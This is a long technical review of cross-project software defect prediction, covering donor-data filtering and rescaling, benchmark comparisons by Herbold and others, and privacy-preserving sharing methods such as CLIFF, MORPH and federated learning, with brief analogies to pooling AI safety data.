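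In the worked example, A, B, C, D and E are all closer to module 1, and the filter keeps only D from that group. Only F is closer to module 2, so the filter keeps it too, and the training set is D and F. *Simplification of Training Data for Cross-Project Defect Prediction* (2014) points out that some local modules may attract no donor modules and so have no influence on the selection. Turhan's filter, by contrast, uses every local module, including unusual ones whose ten nearest donor modules are still a poor match.

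Peters and colleagues reported that their filter usually produced much better predictors than the best existing methods. They later retracted the full paper because of problems in the experiment. The retraction removes the original evidence for the filter but doesn't show that the filter fails, and other researchers have continued to test it.

Another method, which Herbold credits to Ma and colleagues (2012), keeps every donor module but gives the less relevant ones less weight. It counts how many of a donor module's *p* measurements fall between the recipient's lowest and highest values. If the count is *c*, the module's weight is *c* ÷ (*p* − *c* + 1)². With 19 measurements, a module has a weight of 19 if all of them are within range, 4.5 if one is outside, and 0.1 if nine are outside.

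Ma and colleagues trained on NASA data and predicted defects in the Turkish appliances. Mean recall was 90% with either weighting or Turhan's filter, but the mean false alarm rate was 41% with weighting and 50% with the filter. Turhan and colleagues had reported median false alarm rates of 25% to 38% for the same filter on the same three products. Means and medians aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that the results depend heavily on details of the set-up.

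All these methods address covariate shift, a difference in the measurements alone.

### Rescaling the measurements

Rescaling keeps all the donor modules and changes the measurements instead. Herbold describes an early version by Watanabe and colleagues (2008), which multiplies each of the recipient's measurements by the donor's mean and divides it by the recipient's mean. In Jureczko and Madeyski's data, a typical insurance class with 12 dependencies would then count as having five, the open-source average, so a predictor trained on open-source code would treat it as typical. In a test on two projects, this raised mean recall from 50% to 65%, while precision fell from 75% to 73%.

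Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu (2009) took logarithms first and then lined up the medians. In the version described in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (2018), the recipient's median is the reference point, so a donor measurement *m* becomes:

log(1 + *m*) − (donor's median) + (recipient's median)

Both medians are of the logged values. Medians suit software measurements because a few huge modules can greatly shift a mean. The original evidence was limited to one donor product and two recipients. The predictions fitted better for both recipients, though only slightly for one.

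Filtering assumes that a class with 12 dependencies is equally risky at any company, so the recipient should learn from donor classes that also have about 12. Rescaling assumes instead that risk depends on how a class compares with its own company's norm. If 12 dependencies are hard for any programmer to manage, rescaling hides a real danger. But if insurance software naturally needs more dependencies and its programmers are used to them, filtering will pick donor classes that had unusually many for their own companies. A company without bug records can't tell which assumption is right for its code.

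### Transfer component analysis

In *Transfer Defect Learning*, Nam, Pan and Kim (2013) blame the poor results of cross-project prediction largely on differences between projects in the distribution of measurements. They adapted transfer component analysis (TCA), a general machine learning method that replaces the original measurements with new combinations of them. TCA looks for combinations that are distributed similarly in the donor's and recipient's modules, while preserving as much of the variation between modules as possible.

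Suppose a typical donor module has 60 lines and 6 branches, and a typical local module has 100 lines and 10 branches. The companies differ on both measurements, but both have one branch for every ten lines, so a predictor trained on the ratio of branches to lines might work at both. TCA finds such combinations of measurements automatically, though they are usually harder to interpret than a ratio.

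TCA's results depend on how the measurements are scaled beforehand, so Nam and colleagues' extended version, TCA+, compares the two data sets and chooses among several ways of scaling them. They found that TCA+ significantly improved predictions across projects. Like a filter, though, TCA aligns the inputs without using any defect data. Branches per line may be the same at both companies and still be a poor predictor of where the bugs are. If size was the useful predictor, the method may have removed it.

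### Separate models for clusters of modules

Pooling can also go wrong when the donors differ from one another, because merging their data can produce a general rule that fits none of them well. Turhan later called this *source component shift*. For example, Jureczko and Madeyski cite opposite trends in C++ and Java code. A model of the combined data could miss both trends because they would cancel out.

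Menzies and colleagues (2011, 2013) responded by training separate models. According to Herbold, their method groups modules with similar measurements, then uses a neighbouring group to learn rules that describe modules with few defects. In a test on seven products, their measure of the defects remaining in modules that matched the rules was 11 with one set of rules for all the data and four with separate rules. The researchers warned that the percentage improvement could mislead because the numbers were so small. The results also varied more from module to module.

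Unlike a single model, this approach can handle some differences in how measurements relate to defects, but only if the groups' measurements differ. If the C++ and Java modules in the pool have similar measurements, they will land in the same cluster, and their opposing relations will cancel out as before.

### Choosing whole donors

A recipient can also select entire projects. In one of Herbold's methods, the recipient summarises each project by the mean and standard deviation of every measurement, then picks the projects with summaries most similar to its own project's. Herbold tested it on 44 products and counted a prediction as successful if recall was above 70% and precision above 50%. Training on all other projects succeeded for 9% of products, training on the 20 most similar for 18%, and training on a product's own data for 37%.

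Better donors often exist, but they are hard to identify in advance. Zhimin He and colleagues (2012) tried every combination of one, two or three donors for 34 products. By the same standard, only about 2.5% of combinations succeeded, but 18 of the products had at least one successful combination. Finding these combinations required the recipient's actual defect labels. The researchers then trained a decision tree to recognise good combinations from the measurements alone. The tree had 270 separate routes to a successful prediction, and because it was trained on only 34 products, it could easily have learned quirks of those products.

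*Bellwethers* (2017) proposes using one project's data to make predictions for all the others in a group. Researchers test each project as training data for the rest, and the one that gives the best predictions becomes the "bellwether". The aim is to give managers stable lessons on which to base lasting policy, because the lessons drawn from a growing pool keep changing.

The search for a bellwether compares predictions with real defects, so it can reject a project whose measurements look typical but relate to defects in an unusual way. It isn't designed for one particular kind of shift. The search needs labelled data from several members of the group, and a newcomer has to assume that it resembles those members.

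### What a filter on inputs cannot correct

Suppose that two companies each have 500 short modules and 500 long ones, and every module at one has an exact match at the other. The donor's modules are five times as likely to be defective, perhaps because its programmers were rushed.

| | Short modules defective | Long modules defective | Overall defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 20% |
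| Recipient | 10 of 500 (2%) | 30 of 500 (6%) | 4% |

Turhan's filter would find matches at a distance of zero for every local module, but the predictor would still learn that 30% of long modules are defective. A recipient that relied on that rate and inspected all its long modules would expect 150 defective ones but find only 30.

A different distance formula or number of neighbours would not help. By Bayes' theorem, the defect rate among donor modules that have measurements *x* and pass the filter is:

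P(*y* | *x*, kept) = P(kept | *x*, *y*) × P(*y* | *x*) ÷ P(kept | *x*)

The filter ignores labels, so a defective module and a clean one with the same measurements have the same chance of passing. P(kept | *x*, *y*) therefore equals P(kept | *x*), the two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, and P(*y* | *x*) is the same among the kept modules as in all of the donor's data. Filtering changes how many long and short modules the predictor learns from, but not how risky a long module appears to be.

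In this example, long modules are riskier at both companies, so the ranking is still correct, which is enough for a team that only wants to know where to look first. But if the recipient's defect rates were 6% for short modules and 2% for long ones, the filter would still select the same donor modules, and the team would check the long modules first even though the short ones were riskier.

Similar cases occur in real data. Sun, Li and Sun (2018), in *An empirical study of public data quality problems in cross project defect prediction*, examined 65 public data sets of Java classes. In 28 of them, some classes had identical values on all 20 measurements but different defect labels. Conflicts between releases of the same program were often worse. In Log4j, a widely used logging library, 34% of classes were labelled defective in version 1.1 and 92% in version 1.2. Among classes with identical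 measurements in the two versions, Sun and colleagues counted 42 cases with conflicting labels and five with matching labels. A filter would select these version 1.1 classes as the closest possible matches for version 1.2, but most of their labels would be wrong. Some of the increase in the defect rate may reflect more thorough bug reporting rather than worse code, which the filter can't detect either.

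Differences in inputs seem to have caused much of the trouble on the NASA projects, but a new recipient can't assume the same about its own code. To find out, it has to inspect some modules, record which are defective, and compare the results with the predictions. To detect a reversed relation between module length and defects, it needs enough defects among both long and short modules to compare their rates. At a 4% defect rate, 100 inspections would find about four defective modules. By the time the recipient has enough labels for a reliable check, it may also have enough to train its own predictor.

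## How filtered predictors fare in independent comparisons

Most of the evidence for filtering and rescaling comes from the researchers who proposed the methods and chose the test data. Herbold found that other researchers had reused only ten of the published methods in their own case studies. Turhan's filter was the most popular, used nine times as a baseline. Larger comparisons appeared from 2017 onward, with less favorable results.

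### 24 methods on the same data

Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, reran 24 methods from 2008 to 2015, including one of Herbold's own, on 86 software products from five public collections. For each product, they trained the methods on the other products in its collection, excluding other versions of it. They also tested simple alternatives, such as using all the outside data untreated, using the product's own data, and labelling every module defective.

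Researchers disagree about the best way to score a predictor, so Herbold and colleagues used four measures:

- The *F-measure* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either one is low.
- The *G-measure* is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of clean modules that the predictor leaves unflagged.
- *AUC* is the probability that the predictor rates a random defective module as riskier than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.
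- *MCC* is the correlation between the predicted and the true labels. Guessing gives 0.

For each measure and collection, a method received a rank score, which is 1 minus the share of other methods that ranked significantly higher. A score of 0.7 means 30% of the others did significantly better. A method's overall score is the average of its 20 rank scores.

In the first version of the results, Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's rescaling had a perfect score and Turhan's filter came second. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University then noticed that some methods had better average results than others but worse ranks. Herbold and colleagues had mistaken one statistic for another in the output of a statistics package. They published new rankings in *Correction of “A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches”* (2017).

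| Training data | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data, rescaled (Camargo Cruz) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The product's own data | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Outside data, weighted (Ma) | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Outside data, filtered (Turhan) | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Outside data, untreated | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Outside data, rescaled (Watanabe) | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Outside data, separate models for clusters (Menzies) | 0.98 | 0.55 |

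In the rows below the first outside-data method, each corrected score is the average of the 20 rank scores in the correction. The correction also sorts methods into finer groups, so the order within each column is more informative than the change in any one score.

Rescaling stayed in first place, though Herbold and colleagues call the differences between methods small. Simply merging the outside data, untreated, ranked above 17 of the 24 published methods. The score for predictors trained on a team's own data is probably too high, because the researchers trained on a random 90% of a release and tested on the rest. The predictor therefore learned from bugs in the same release, which a real team would not yet have found.

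Transfer component analysis was too slow for a proper comparison. Herbold and colleagues allowed each calculation a day on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the method finished only on the smallest collection. Herbold later tried a computing cluster but could not get a result for 17,681 modules within 48 hours.

### Where the filter helped

The near tie between filtered and untreated data hides large differences between the collections. These are the corrected rank scores, averaged over the four measures:

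| Collection | Products | Filtered | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jureczko (open-source and student Java code) | 62 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NASA | 12 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| AEEEM (open-source Java code) | 5 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| NetGene (open-source code) | 4 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| ReLink | 3 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The filter did better in the three collections that contain 79 of the 86 products. The overall score gives each collection equal weight, so ReLink's three products count as much as Jureczko's 62. A company choosing between the two options could reasonably give the larger collections more weight, which would favour the filter.

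The failures may have simple causes. NetGene has 465 measurements per module, compared with 20 in the Jureczko collection, and a filter that compares modules on hundreds of measurements can easily match them on irrelevant ones. In ReLink, each product has only two possible donors, so the filter has little to choose from. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

Even in the Jureczko collection, the filter's advantage depends on the measure. Herbold and colleagues report an average F-measure of 0.50 with filtered data and 0.28 with untreated data, and a G-measure of 0.64 compared with 0.35. But AUC was almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.72. AUC depends only on how a predictor ranks the modules, so the filter barely improved the ranking. It mainly led to a better cutoff between flagged and unflagged modules, and a recipient might have gained much of that benefit by moving the cutoff without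 filtering. Some of the gain may also come from the logarithms Turhan's method applies to the data, because the untreated data kept their raw values.

### How often the predictions were good enough

Herbold and colleagues also applied the standard from the 622-pair experiment, which requires precision, recall and accuracy of at least 0.75. At least one of the 24 methods met it on ten of the 86 products. Nine of those ten had fewer than 100 modules, so a few lucky predictions could have decided the result. The tenth was the only success among the 65 larger products.

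No single method met the standard on more than four products. Labelling every module defective also met it on four, because at least three-quarters of the modules in those products were defective (99% in one release of Xalan, an open-source Java program). Predictors trained on a product's own data met the standard on at most 13 products, so it is hard for them to meet too.

The options also performed about equally under a looser standard of 70% recall and 50% precision. Predictors trained on a product's own data met it on 19 products, the best method for using outside data met it on about 19, and labelling everything defective met it on 18. Herbold and colleagues concluded that cross-project prediction was not yet good enough for practical use.

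Herbold and colleagues found that earlier papers looked more encouraging partly because many of them tested a small selection of products. When Herbold and colleagues repeated their analysis on ten products that an earlier paper had selected from the Jureczko collection, the average F-measure rose from 0.32 to 0.36 and the G-measure from 0.38 to 0.43.

### Labelling every module defective

None of these measures accounts for what a missed bug or an unnecessary inspection costs. In *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, Herbold compared 26 methods on three measures that do. Only the Jureczko and AEEEM collections had the bug counts and module sizes that these three measures require.

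The first measure is the cost of following the predictions exactly:

cost = (false alarms + 15 × missed defects) ÷ number of modules

In published estimates, a defect after release costs 15 to 50 times as much as extra checking beforehand, and Herbold used 15. The second measure is the share of defects that a team finds by inspecting the 20% of the code that the predictor ranks as riskiest. The third, called AUCEC, combines the results for every amount of code the team could inspect, from none to all of it.

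Labelling every module defective came first overall, with a rank score of 0.994. On the first measure, its average cost in the Jureczko collection was 0.53, compared with 2.92 for Camargo Cruz's rescaling and 3.88 for Turhan's filter. Only one method ranked significantly higher than labelling everything defective, on one measure in one collection, and its designers had trained it to treat a missed defect as 15 times worse than a false alarm. The cost ranking of the methods was almost uncorrelated with their ranking on the four earlier measures.

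A team that labels every module defective is doing without a predictor and inspecting all its code. This strategy wins when defects are common, as some arithmetic shows. Take a product with 1,000 modules and a predictor with the filter's typical results on the NASA projects, a recall of 68% and a false alarm rate of 32%. Costs are in units of one unnecessary inspection:

| Defect rate | Missed defective modules | False alarms | Cost of following the predictor | Cost of inspecting everything |
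|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 288 | 768 | 900 |
| 17% | 54 | 266 | 1,076 | 830 |
| 34% | 109 | 211 | 1,846 | 660 |

The defect rate is 17% in the AEEEM collection and 34% in the Jureczko collection. At 34%, following the predictor costs nearly three times as much as inspecting everything, and it would be cheaper only if a missed defect cost less than about four inspections. At 10%, the predictor is cheaper. The two strategies break even at a defect rate of about 12%, close to the 13% of a typical project in Turhan's data. Herbold's result is therefore weaker evidence about software in which defects are rare.

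### Sorting modules by size

The second and third measures are more realistic for a team that cannot inspect everything, but the trained predictors did no better on them. Labelling every module defective does not rank the modules, so Herbold broke the ties by size and put the smallest first. A team that inspected 20% of the code in this order would find 34% of the defects in the Jureczko products and 32% in the AEEEM products, and no method did significantly better.

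Starting with small modules works because the budget is measured in lines of code. Suppose 20 classes have 50 lines each, and each has a 10% chance of containing a bug, while one class has 1,000 lines and a 60% chance. The long class is the riskiest, but inspecting it finds 0.6 buggy classes on average, while inspecting the 20 short classes, which have the same total number of lines, finds two. The advantage shrinks if programmers need time to understand each new class, however short, because a line count leaves out that time.

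*How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (Zhou et al., 2018) tested two rules based on module size that need no training data. One treats larger modules as more likely to be defective, and the other treats smaller ones as more likely. The paper compared the rules with the results that other researchers had reported for their own cross-project methods, on the same data sets and measures. The rules performed about as well as most of the methods, or better. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (Chen et al., 2019) examined methods that learn from projects whose measurements differ from those of the target project. Five of these methods were not significantly better than some simple size rules on two measures that ignore the effort of inspecting modules.

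I think the strongest evidence against pooling defect data is that a company receiving pooled data could have gotten much of the benefit by sorting its own files by length, without negotiating for data from other companies.

### The case for outside data

Rahman, Posnett and Devanbu proposed AUCEC in 2012 and used it to defend cross-project prediction. Recall and precision describe a predictor at a single cutoff, but a testing team can work down a ranked list until its time runs out, so the useful measure is how many bugs the team finds per line it inspects. A predictor that flags far too many modules at its usual cutoff may still rank the worst ones near the top. They argued that data from other projects look much better by this measure than earlier experiments had suggested.

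Herbold used the same measure and reached a more negative conclusion, but the two results are compatible because predictors trained on outside data can do about as well as those trained on local data even if neither does better than sorting by size. Herbold's cost comparison doesn't include predictors trained on a product's own data, so it doesn't show whether local data would have done better.

Hosseini and colleagues compared outside data with own data in a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. The table shows the average difference in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean outside data did better.

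| Measure | Results grouped by study | Results grouped by data set |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | +0.27 (−0.35 to 0.88) | +0.25 (0.04 to 0.46) |
| Precision | −0.56 (−0.77 to −0.36) | −1.13 (−1.54 to −0.71) |
| F-measure | −0.01 (−1.07 to 1.06) | −0.69 (−0.98 to −0.41) |
| AUC | −0.58 (−1.20 to 0.03) | −0.87 (−1.34 to −0.40) |

Outside data do better only on recall, and that advantage is uncertain when the results are grouped by study. The F-measure shows no difference in one column and a clear advantage for own data in the other. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that own data perform better overall. The true gap may be wider than the table suggests, because the studies usually compared their best new methods for outside data with fairly basic predictors trained on own data.

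Some evidence from industry is more favourable. Hosseini and colleagues cite a study that used data from very different industries and reported that inspection effort fell by 72%, although the predictions were less accurate than those from a company's own data.

The same predictor can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. A team that must not miss a bug cares most about recall, where outside data do best. A team with a small budget cares about the order in which files are listed for inspection, where sorting by file length is hard to beat. Developers who pool AI safety data could disagree in the same way about whether the pool works, so they should agree on how much weight to give missed problems and false alarms before anyone sees the results.

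### What the benchmarks leave out

Neither benchmark directly tests data sharing between companies. Herbold and colleagues removed 27 releases of proprietary software from the Jureczko collection to avoid mixing them with open-source code, which left the NASA projects as the main industrial data. They also mention a 2015 study of automotive software. In that study, the defective modules in the training data had largely different measurements from those in the target product, so a predictor trained on such data would flag the wrong modules.

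The benchmarks also include no methods later than 2016, and only predictors that work from tables of measurements. Herbold and colleagues excluded a 2014 method that learned from the text of the source code. Their rankings therefore can't be extended to language models, which work from the code itself and can use information that line and branch counts leave out. Such a model might also reduce the need for donors' tables, because it has already been trained on a great deal of other people's code.

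### Recipients that already have their own data

Most of these comparisons assume that the company receiving the data has no bug records of its own. Large AI developers already have test results and logs from their own models, so they are more like a software company deciding whether to add other companies' data to its own. Turhan and colleagues examined this case in two studies of mixed data, whose results for individual products appear above.

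*Empirical evaluation of mixed-project defect prediction models* (Turhan, Tosun and Bener, 2011) used ten proprietary projects from two organisations. Adding outside data slightly improved predictions in a few cases, but the researchers could not identify what those cases had in common. They concluded that the extra data was not worth adding, and that a company should consider outside data only if it collects none of its own.

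The larger study, *Empirical evaluation of the effects of mixed project data on learning defect predictors* (2013), covered 73 versions of 41 projects. When a project had its full history, adding outside data produced a small but statistically significant improvement. The effect size was *g* = 0.25, meaning the average result was a quarter of a standard deviation better with mixed data than with local data alone. If the results follow a bell curve, a typical mixed predictor would beat about 60% of the local ones, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The researchers judged this improvement too small to justify the work of collecting the outside data.

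Projects with little history gained more. A predictor trained on outside data and a tenth of the local data performed about as well as one trained on all the local data. This could save a project in its first months a long wait for more local data.

If AI safety data behave similarly, the developers with the most records to contribute would gain the least from a pool, at least for problems they already see often. New developers would gain more. A large developer might also gain more when it faces a type of failure it has rarely or never recorded, because it would have little more data on that failure than a new developer has. A pool that relies on large developers for most of its data would then have to offer them something other than better predictions of routine problems.

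## How companies can share defect data without exposing it

A rival who already knows a few facts about a software module can find its row in a shared table and read the other values, even if the names have been removed. *LACE* (Peters, 2014), a dissertation on sharing defect data, describes methods that discard most of the records and alter those that remain. With newer methods, companies keep all their records and share only trained models.

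### How a rival could look up a module

Peters illustrates the problem with eight classes from Ant, a tool for building Java programs. Some of the columns are below:

| Row | Methods | Connections to other classes | Classes that use it | Lines | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 395 | Clean |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 297 | Defective |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 58 | Clean |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 310 | Clean |
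| 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 136 | Clean |
| 6 | 5 | 12 | 11 | 59 | Clean |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 59 | Clean |
| 8 | 14 | 24 | 20 | 822 | Defective |

Suppose a rival knows that a certain class has more than eight connections and that no other class uses it. Only row 4 fits, so the rival learns that the class has 310 lines and no recorded bugs. The rival can use figures like these to estimate what the code costs to maintain.

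Two standard defences come from privacy research. *k-anonymity* replaces exact values with ranges until every row has the same identifying values as at least *k* − 1 others. A rival searching for one row then finds a group, but if all the classes in that group are about the same length, the rival still learns the length. *Data swapping* exchanges values between rows within a column. This preserves each column's overall distribution but weakens the links between columns, which a predictor also needs.

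### CLIFF and MORPH

Peters and colleagues developed a pair of algorithms specifically for defect data. CLIFF decides which records to share, on the principle that a few well-chosen records can train a predictor about as well as the full set. It divides each measurement into ranges and calculates how strongly each range points to one label. For the label "clean", the formula is:

power = *c*² ÷ (*c* + *d*)

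Here *c* is the share of all rows that are clean and in the range, and *d* is the share of all rows that are defective and in the range. Four of the eight Ant classes have three to six methods, and all four are clean, so *c* is 0.5, *d* is 0 and the power is 0.5. The range from seven to 14 methods contains two clean classes and two defective ones, so its power is 0.125.

CLIFF scores each row by multiplying the powers in that row, then keeps the highest-scoring rows for each label, typically the top 10% or 20%. In the Ant example, it keeps row 3, a tiny clean class, and row 8, the largest defective one, and the company doesn't share the other six rows.

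MORPH then changes every measurement in the rows that CLIFF kept:

*y* = *x* ± (*x* − *z*) × *r*

The original value is *x*, and *z* is the same measurement in the nearest row with the opposite label. The number *r* is random, and in the first version it lay between 0.15 and 0.35. Row 8's nearest clean neighbour among the kept rows is row 3. If *r* is 0.2, the calculation is:

| | Methods | Connections | Lines |
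|---|---|---|---|
| Row 8 (*x*) | 14 | 24 | 822 |
| Row 3 (*z*) | 3 | 1 | 58 |
| Size of the change | 2.2 | 4.6 | 152.8 |
| Row 8 moved away from row 3 | 16 | 29 | 975 |
| Row 8 moved towards row 3 | 12 | 19 | 669 |

A rival who searches for a class with 24 connections now finds nothing, and the published length is wrong by 153 lines. The row is still labelled "defective", and because it has moved at most a fifth of the way to its nearest clean neighbour, a predictor will probably still learn the right pattern from it.

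Peters writes that MORPH never pushes a record across the boundary between the labels, but this depends on *r*. In the dissertation, Peters allowed any value from 0 to 1 and settled on 0.3 to 1. At *r* = 1, a record that moves towards its neighbour ends up with the same values as that neighbour but the opposite label. The formula can also produce impossible values. If row 3 moved away from row 8 with *r* = 0.2, it would have about −95 lines.

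### How Peters scored privacy

Peters measures privacy with the *increased privacy ratio*, the share of simulated attacks that fail. In each attack, the attacker knows something about a class, such as that it has 7 to 14 methods. The attacker finds the matching rows in the disguised table and guesses that the class's length falls in the most common range among them. The attack succeeds if the original table would have led to the same guess. Peters ran up to 1,000 random attacks on each table. The original table scores 0%, and a table without the length column scores 100%.

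These scores are easy to overrate. Peters divided lengths into ten ranges with about the same number of classes in each, so a blind guess would be right roughly one time in ten, giving a score of about 90%. A score of 75% therefore means that an attacker guesses better with the disguised table than without it.

The score also depends on which column the owner considers sensitive. On one data set, CLIFF and MORPH scored 75% for lines of code but only 44% for the number of subclasses. Subclass counts are so unevenly distributed that guessing the most common value is usually right, however the data is disguised.

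The score rises as the attacker learns more. For lines of code, it rose from 75% with one known fact to 92% with four. Peters calls this counter-intuitive and suggests that a more specific search is more likely to miss the altered record. A search that finds nothing counts as a failed attack, although a real attacker could drop a fact and try again. Peters acknowledges that the simulation leaves out other kinds of knowledge, such as information about related files.

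### Comparison with the standard defences

Peters and colleagues first compared CLIFF and MORPH with data swapping and k-anonymity in a 2013 paper. Peters later intended to show that the settings recommended there worked on many data sets, found that they did not, and repeated the comparison with a wider range of settings. The data came from ten open-source Java products. The first test used Ant as the donor and the text editor jEdit as the recipient, with lines of code as the sensitive column. These are the ranges over 24 runs:

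| Disguise | Privacy score | G-measure |
|---|---|---|
| CLIFF and MORPH | 59–82% | 72–77% |
| Data swapping | 10–66% | 64–74% |
| k-anonymity | 10–52% | 35–72% |

CLIFF and MORPH gave good predictions at every setting. With k-anonymity, the settings that protected the data best tended to ruin the predictions.

Peters then took the best settings for each method and used the other nine products, one at a time, as donors for jEdit:

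| Training data | Median privacy score | Median G-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 73% |
| CLIFF and MORPH | 71% | 69% |
| Data swapping | 61% | 62% |
| k-anonymity | 51% | 59% |

The median loss from CLIFF and MORPH was therefore about four points, but it varied widely. The G-measure fell from 71% to 52% for POI, a library for reading Microsoft Office files, and rose from 58% to 68% for Velocity, a template engine. Peters reports no significant loss for any of the three methods. Under the same statistical test, the nine published figures show no significant loss for CLIFF and MORPH, but they do show significant losses for swapping and k-anonymity. All the results are for a single recipient, and Peters had chosen the settings using predictions for that recipient.

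### Passing a collection from owner to owner

With CLIFF, each company shares a fixed percentage of its records, so a company with more data has to reveal more. Peters, Menzies and Layman (2015), in *LACE2*, addressed this by having several owners build one collection together. The dissertation tests a scheme of this kind:

1. Each owner runs CLIFF on its own records, behind its own firewall.
2. One owner, chosen at random, selects records that differ from one another, disguises them with MORPH and starts the collection.
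3. The next owner compares its records with the collection. It leaves out any record that is close to one with the same label, then disguises and adds the rest.
4. The collection moves on until every owner has had a turn. Recipients can then train on it.

"Close" means within a tenth of the distance between the two records that are farthest apart in the first owner's data. The scheme needs at least three owners because, with only two, each could remove its own records and see what the other contributed.

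Peters tested it with three insurance projects as the owners and the ten open-source products as recipients. Only about 2% of the projects' 6,027 classes ended up in the collection. Every owner's privacy score was at least 99% for lines of code, but between 16% and 42% for the number of subclasses. One software company had developed all three projects, so real competitors might have contributed more varied records.

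Predictors trained on the original insurance data found 31% of the defective classes, with a false alarm rate of 6%. Predictors trained on the collection found 76%, but with a false alarm rate of 66%. The average G-measure was almost the same, at 45% and 46%. However, the gap between recall and the false alarm rate narrowed, so predictors trained on the collection seem to have flagged far more classes but separated defective from clean ones less well. This may be partly because the rule for adding records does not preserve the original proportion of defective classes.

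### Federated learning

In federated learning, owners share no records at all. They train one model together in repeated rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model to every owner.
2. Each owner improves the model using its own records.
3. The owners send back their versions of the model.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to owners with more records, and begins the next round.

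Defect researchers have mostly tried this with logistic regression, which predicts defects from a weighted sum of the measurements, so the model is a short list of weights. Suppose a company with 800 modules calculates a weight of 0.4 for module length, and a company with 200 modules calculates 0.9. The new shared weight is the average of the two, weighted by each company's number of modules, or 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5.

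A 2023 method called FLR follows this procedure. Almity, from 2024, changes the averaging to take account of how evenly each owner's records divide between the two labels, and how well its model learns the rarer label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Knowledge Enhancement for Privacy-Preserving Cross-Project Defect Prediction*, compared both with their own method, FedDP, and with ordinary training on pooled records. These are the averages for 13 Java products:

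| Method | Precision | Recall | F-measure | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled records | 47% | 63% | 49.2% | 0.68 |
| FLR | 49% | 54% | 46.7% | 0.67 |
| Almity | 49% | 53% | 46.6% | 0.66 |
| FedDP | 49% | 60% | 48.9% | 0.68 |

FLR, which leaves each owner's records where they are, scored about 2.4 points lower on F-measure than pooling the data, because it found fewer of the defects. This gap may overstate the effect of not sharing records, because the pooled data included a public product, Camel, that FLR did not use. FLR also scored higher than pooling on six of the 13 products. However, the experiment treated each release of a product as a separate company, even when two releases were of the same program. Real companies' data could differ more, and averaging the owners' models works less well when those models differ.

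FedDP recovers most of the loss by using Camel's records as a shared reference. The server runs each owner's model on these records and combines the predictions, giving more weight to owners whose data resemble the record. It then trains the averaged model to reproduce the combined predictions, a technique called knowledge distillation. The server never uses Camel's defect labels. When Wang and colleagues trained the averaged model on those labels directly, the F-measure fell to 44.2%.

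The researchers compared the methods' accuracy and number of rounds but did not try to attack any of them. They treat the data as private because the records stay with their owners. Malik and colleagues raised the risk that the data could be reconstructed from a shared model, and that risk remains. FedDP also gives the server more information than an average would, because it needs every owner's individual model.

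### Whether a recipient can still filter

MORPH can disrupt local filtering because it deliberately alters the donor's measurements, which the filter compares with the recipient's. In the earlier filtering example, the best match for a local module with 200 lines and 20 branches was donor module D, which was clean and had 180 lines and 20 branches, at a distance of 0.11. D's nearest defective neighbour was module C, with 40 lines and five branches. With *r* = 0.35, MORPH would put D at a distance of about 0.3 from the local module if it moved D away from C, or 0.5 if it moved D toward C. With *r* = 1, D could land on C, at a distance of 2.12, and the filter would probably discard D, the most relevant record in the pool.

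CLIFF creates a different problem because it chooses records before anyone knows who will receive them. The two Ant classes it kept have 58 and 822 lines. A recipient with a 300-line class would find no close match, even though Ant's owner has classes with 297 and 310 lines.

Peters tested the combination by applying the nearest-neighbour filter of Turhan and colleagues to the insurance collection, with five neighbours instead of ten:

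| Training data | Recall | False alarm rate | Gap | G-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records, unfiltered | 31% | 6% | 25 points | 45% |
| Disguised collection, unfiltered | 76% | 66% | 9 points | 46% |
| Disguised collection, filtered | 51% | 33% | 18 points | 50% |

The filter halved the false alarm rate and doubled the gap, so it can still find useful similarities in disguised data. But the gap stayed smaller than with the original records, and the filter failed badly for two recipients, with recall falling from 73% to 5% for Camel and from 92% to 15% for Velocity. Peters attributes this to how little those products resemble the insurance projects.

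The experiment probably overstates how well the combination works. Peters chose the three insurance projects because a comparison of the undisguised data showed they were relatively similar to the open-source products. Peters also chose five neighbours after trying different numbers on the same projects. The results do not include the filter on undisguised records, so they can't show how much the disguise reduced the filter's accuracy.

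Owners can also measure similarity before anything leaves the company, as in FedDP. Each owner calculates the average cosine similarity between its modules and each of Camel's records, and sends the server only these scores. (Cosine similarity is high when two lists of numbers have similar proportions.) Using the scores raised the F-measure by 0.3 points in one version of FedDP and 0.5 in another, so owners can make use of similarity without sharing their data, though the benefit was small.

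However, the scores show which owners resemble Camel, not which resemble the recipient. Owners could instead compare their modules with the recipient's, but the recipient would first have to share its measurements. It might agree to this if its code is new and reveals little, but not if it competes with the donors.

Similarity scores can also reveal the average proportions of an owner's modules, such as the typical number of branches relative to lines. The average cosine similarity between a public record and the owner's modules depends only on that record and these averages. If each module has 20 measurements, the scores for 20 sufficiently varied public records are enough to calculate the averages exactly. In the FedDP experiment, the server sampled 700 public records in each round.

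### Hiding facts about the whole company

Those averages describe a whole company rather than a single module, and the methods above mainly protect individual records. A company may care more about hiding its overall defect rate. Customers might mind learning that a third of a product had bugs, even if they are unlikely to mind a bug in one class. AI developers with trade secrets might similarly worry more about revealing how often their models fail than about revealing one test result.

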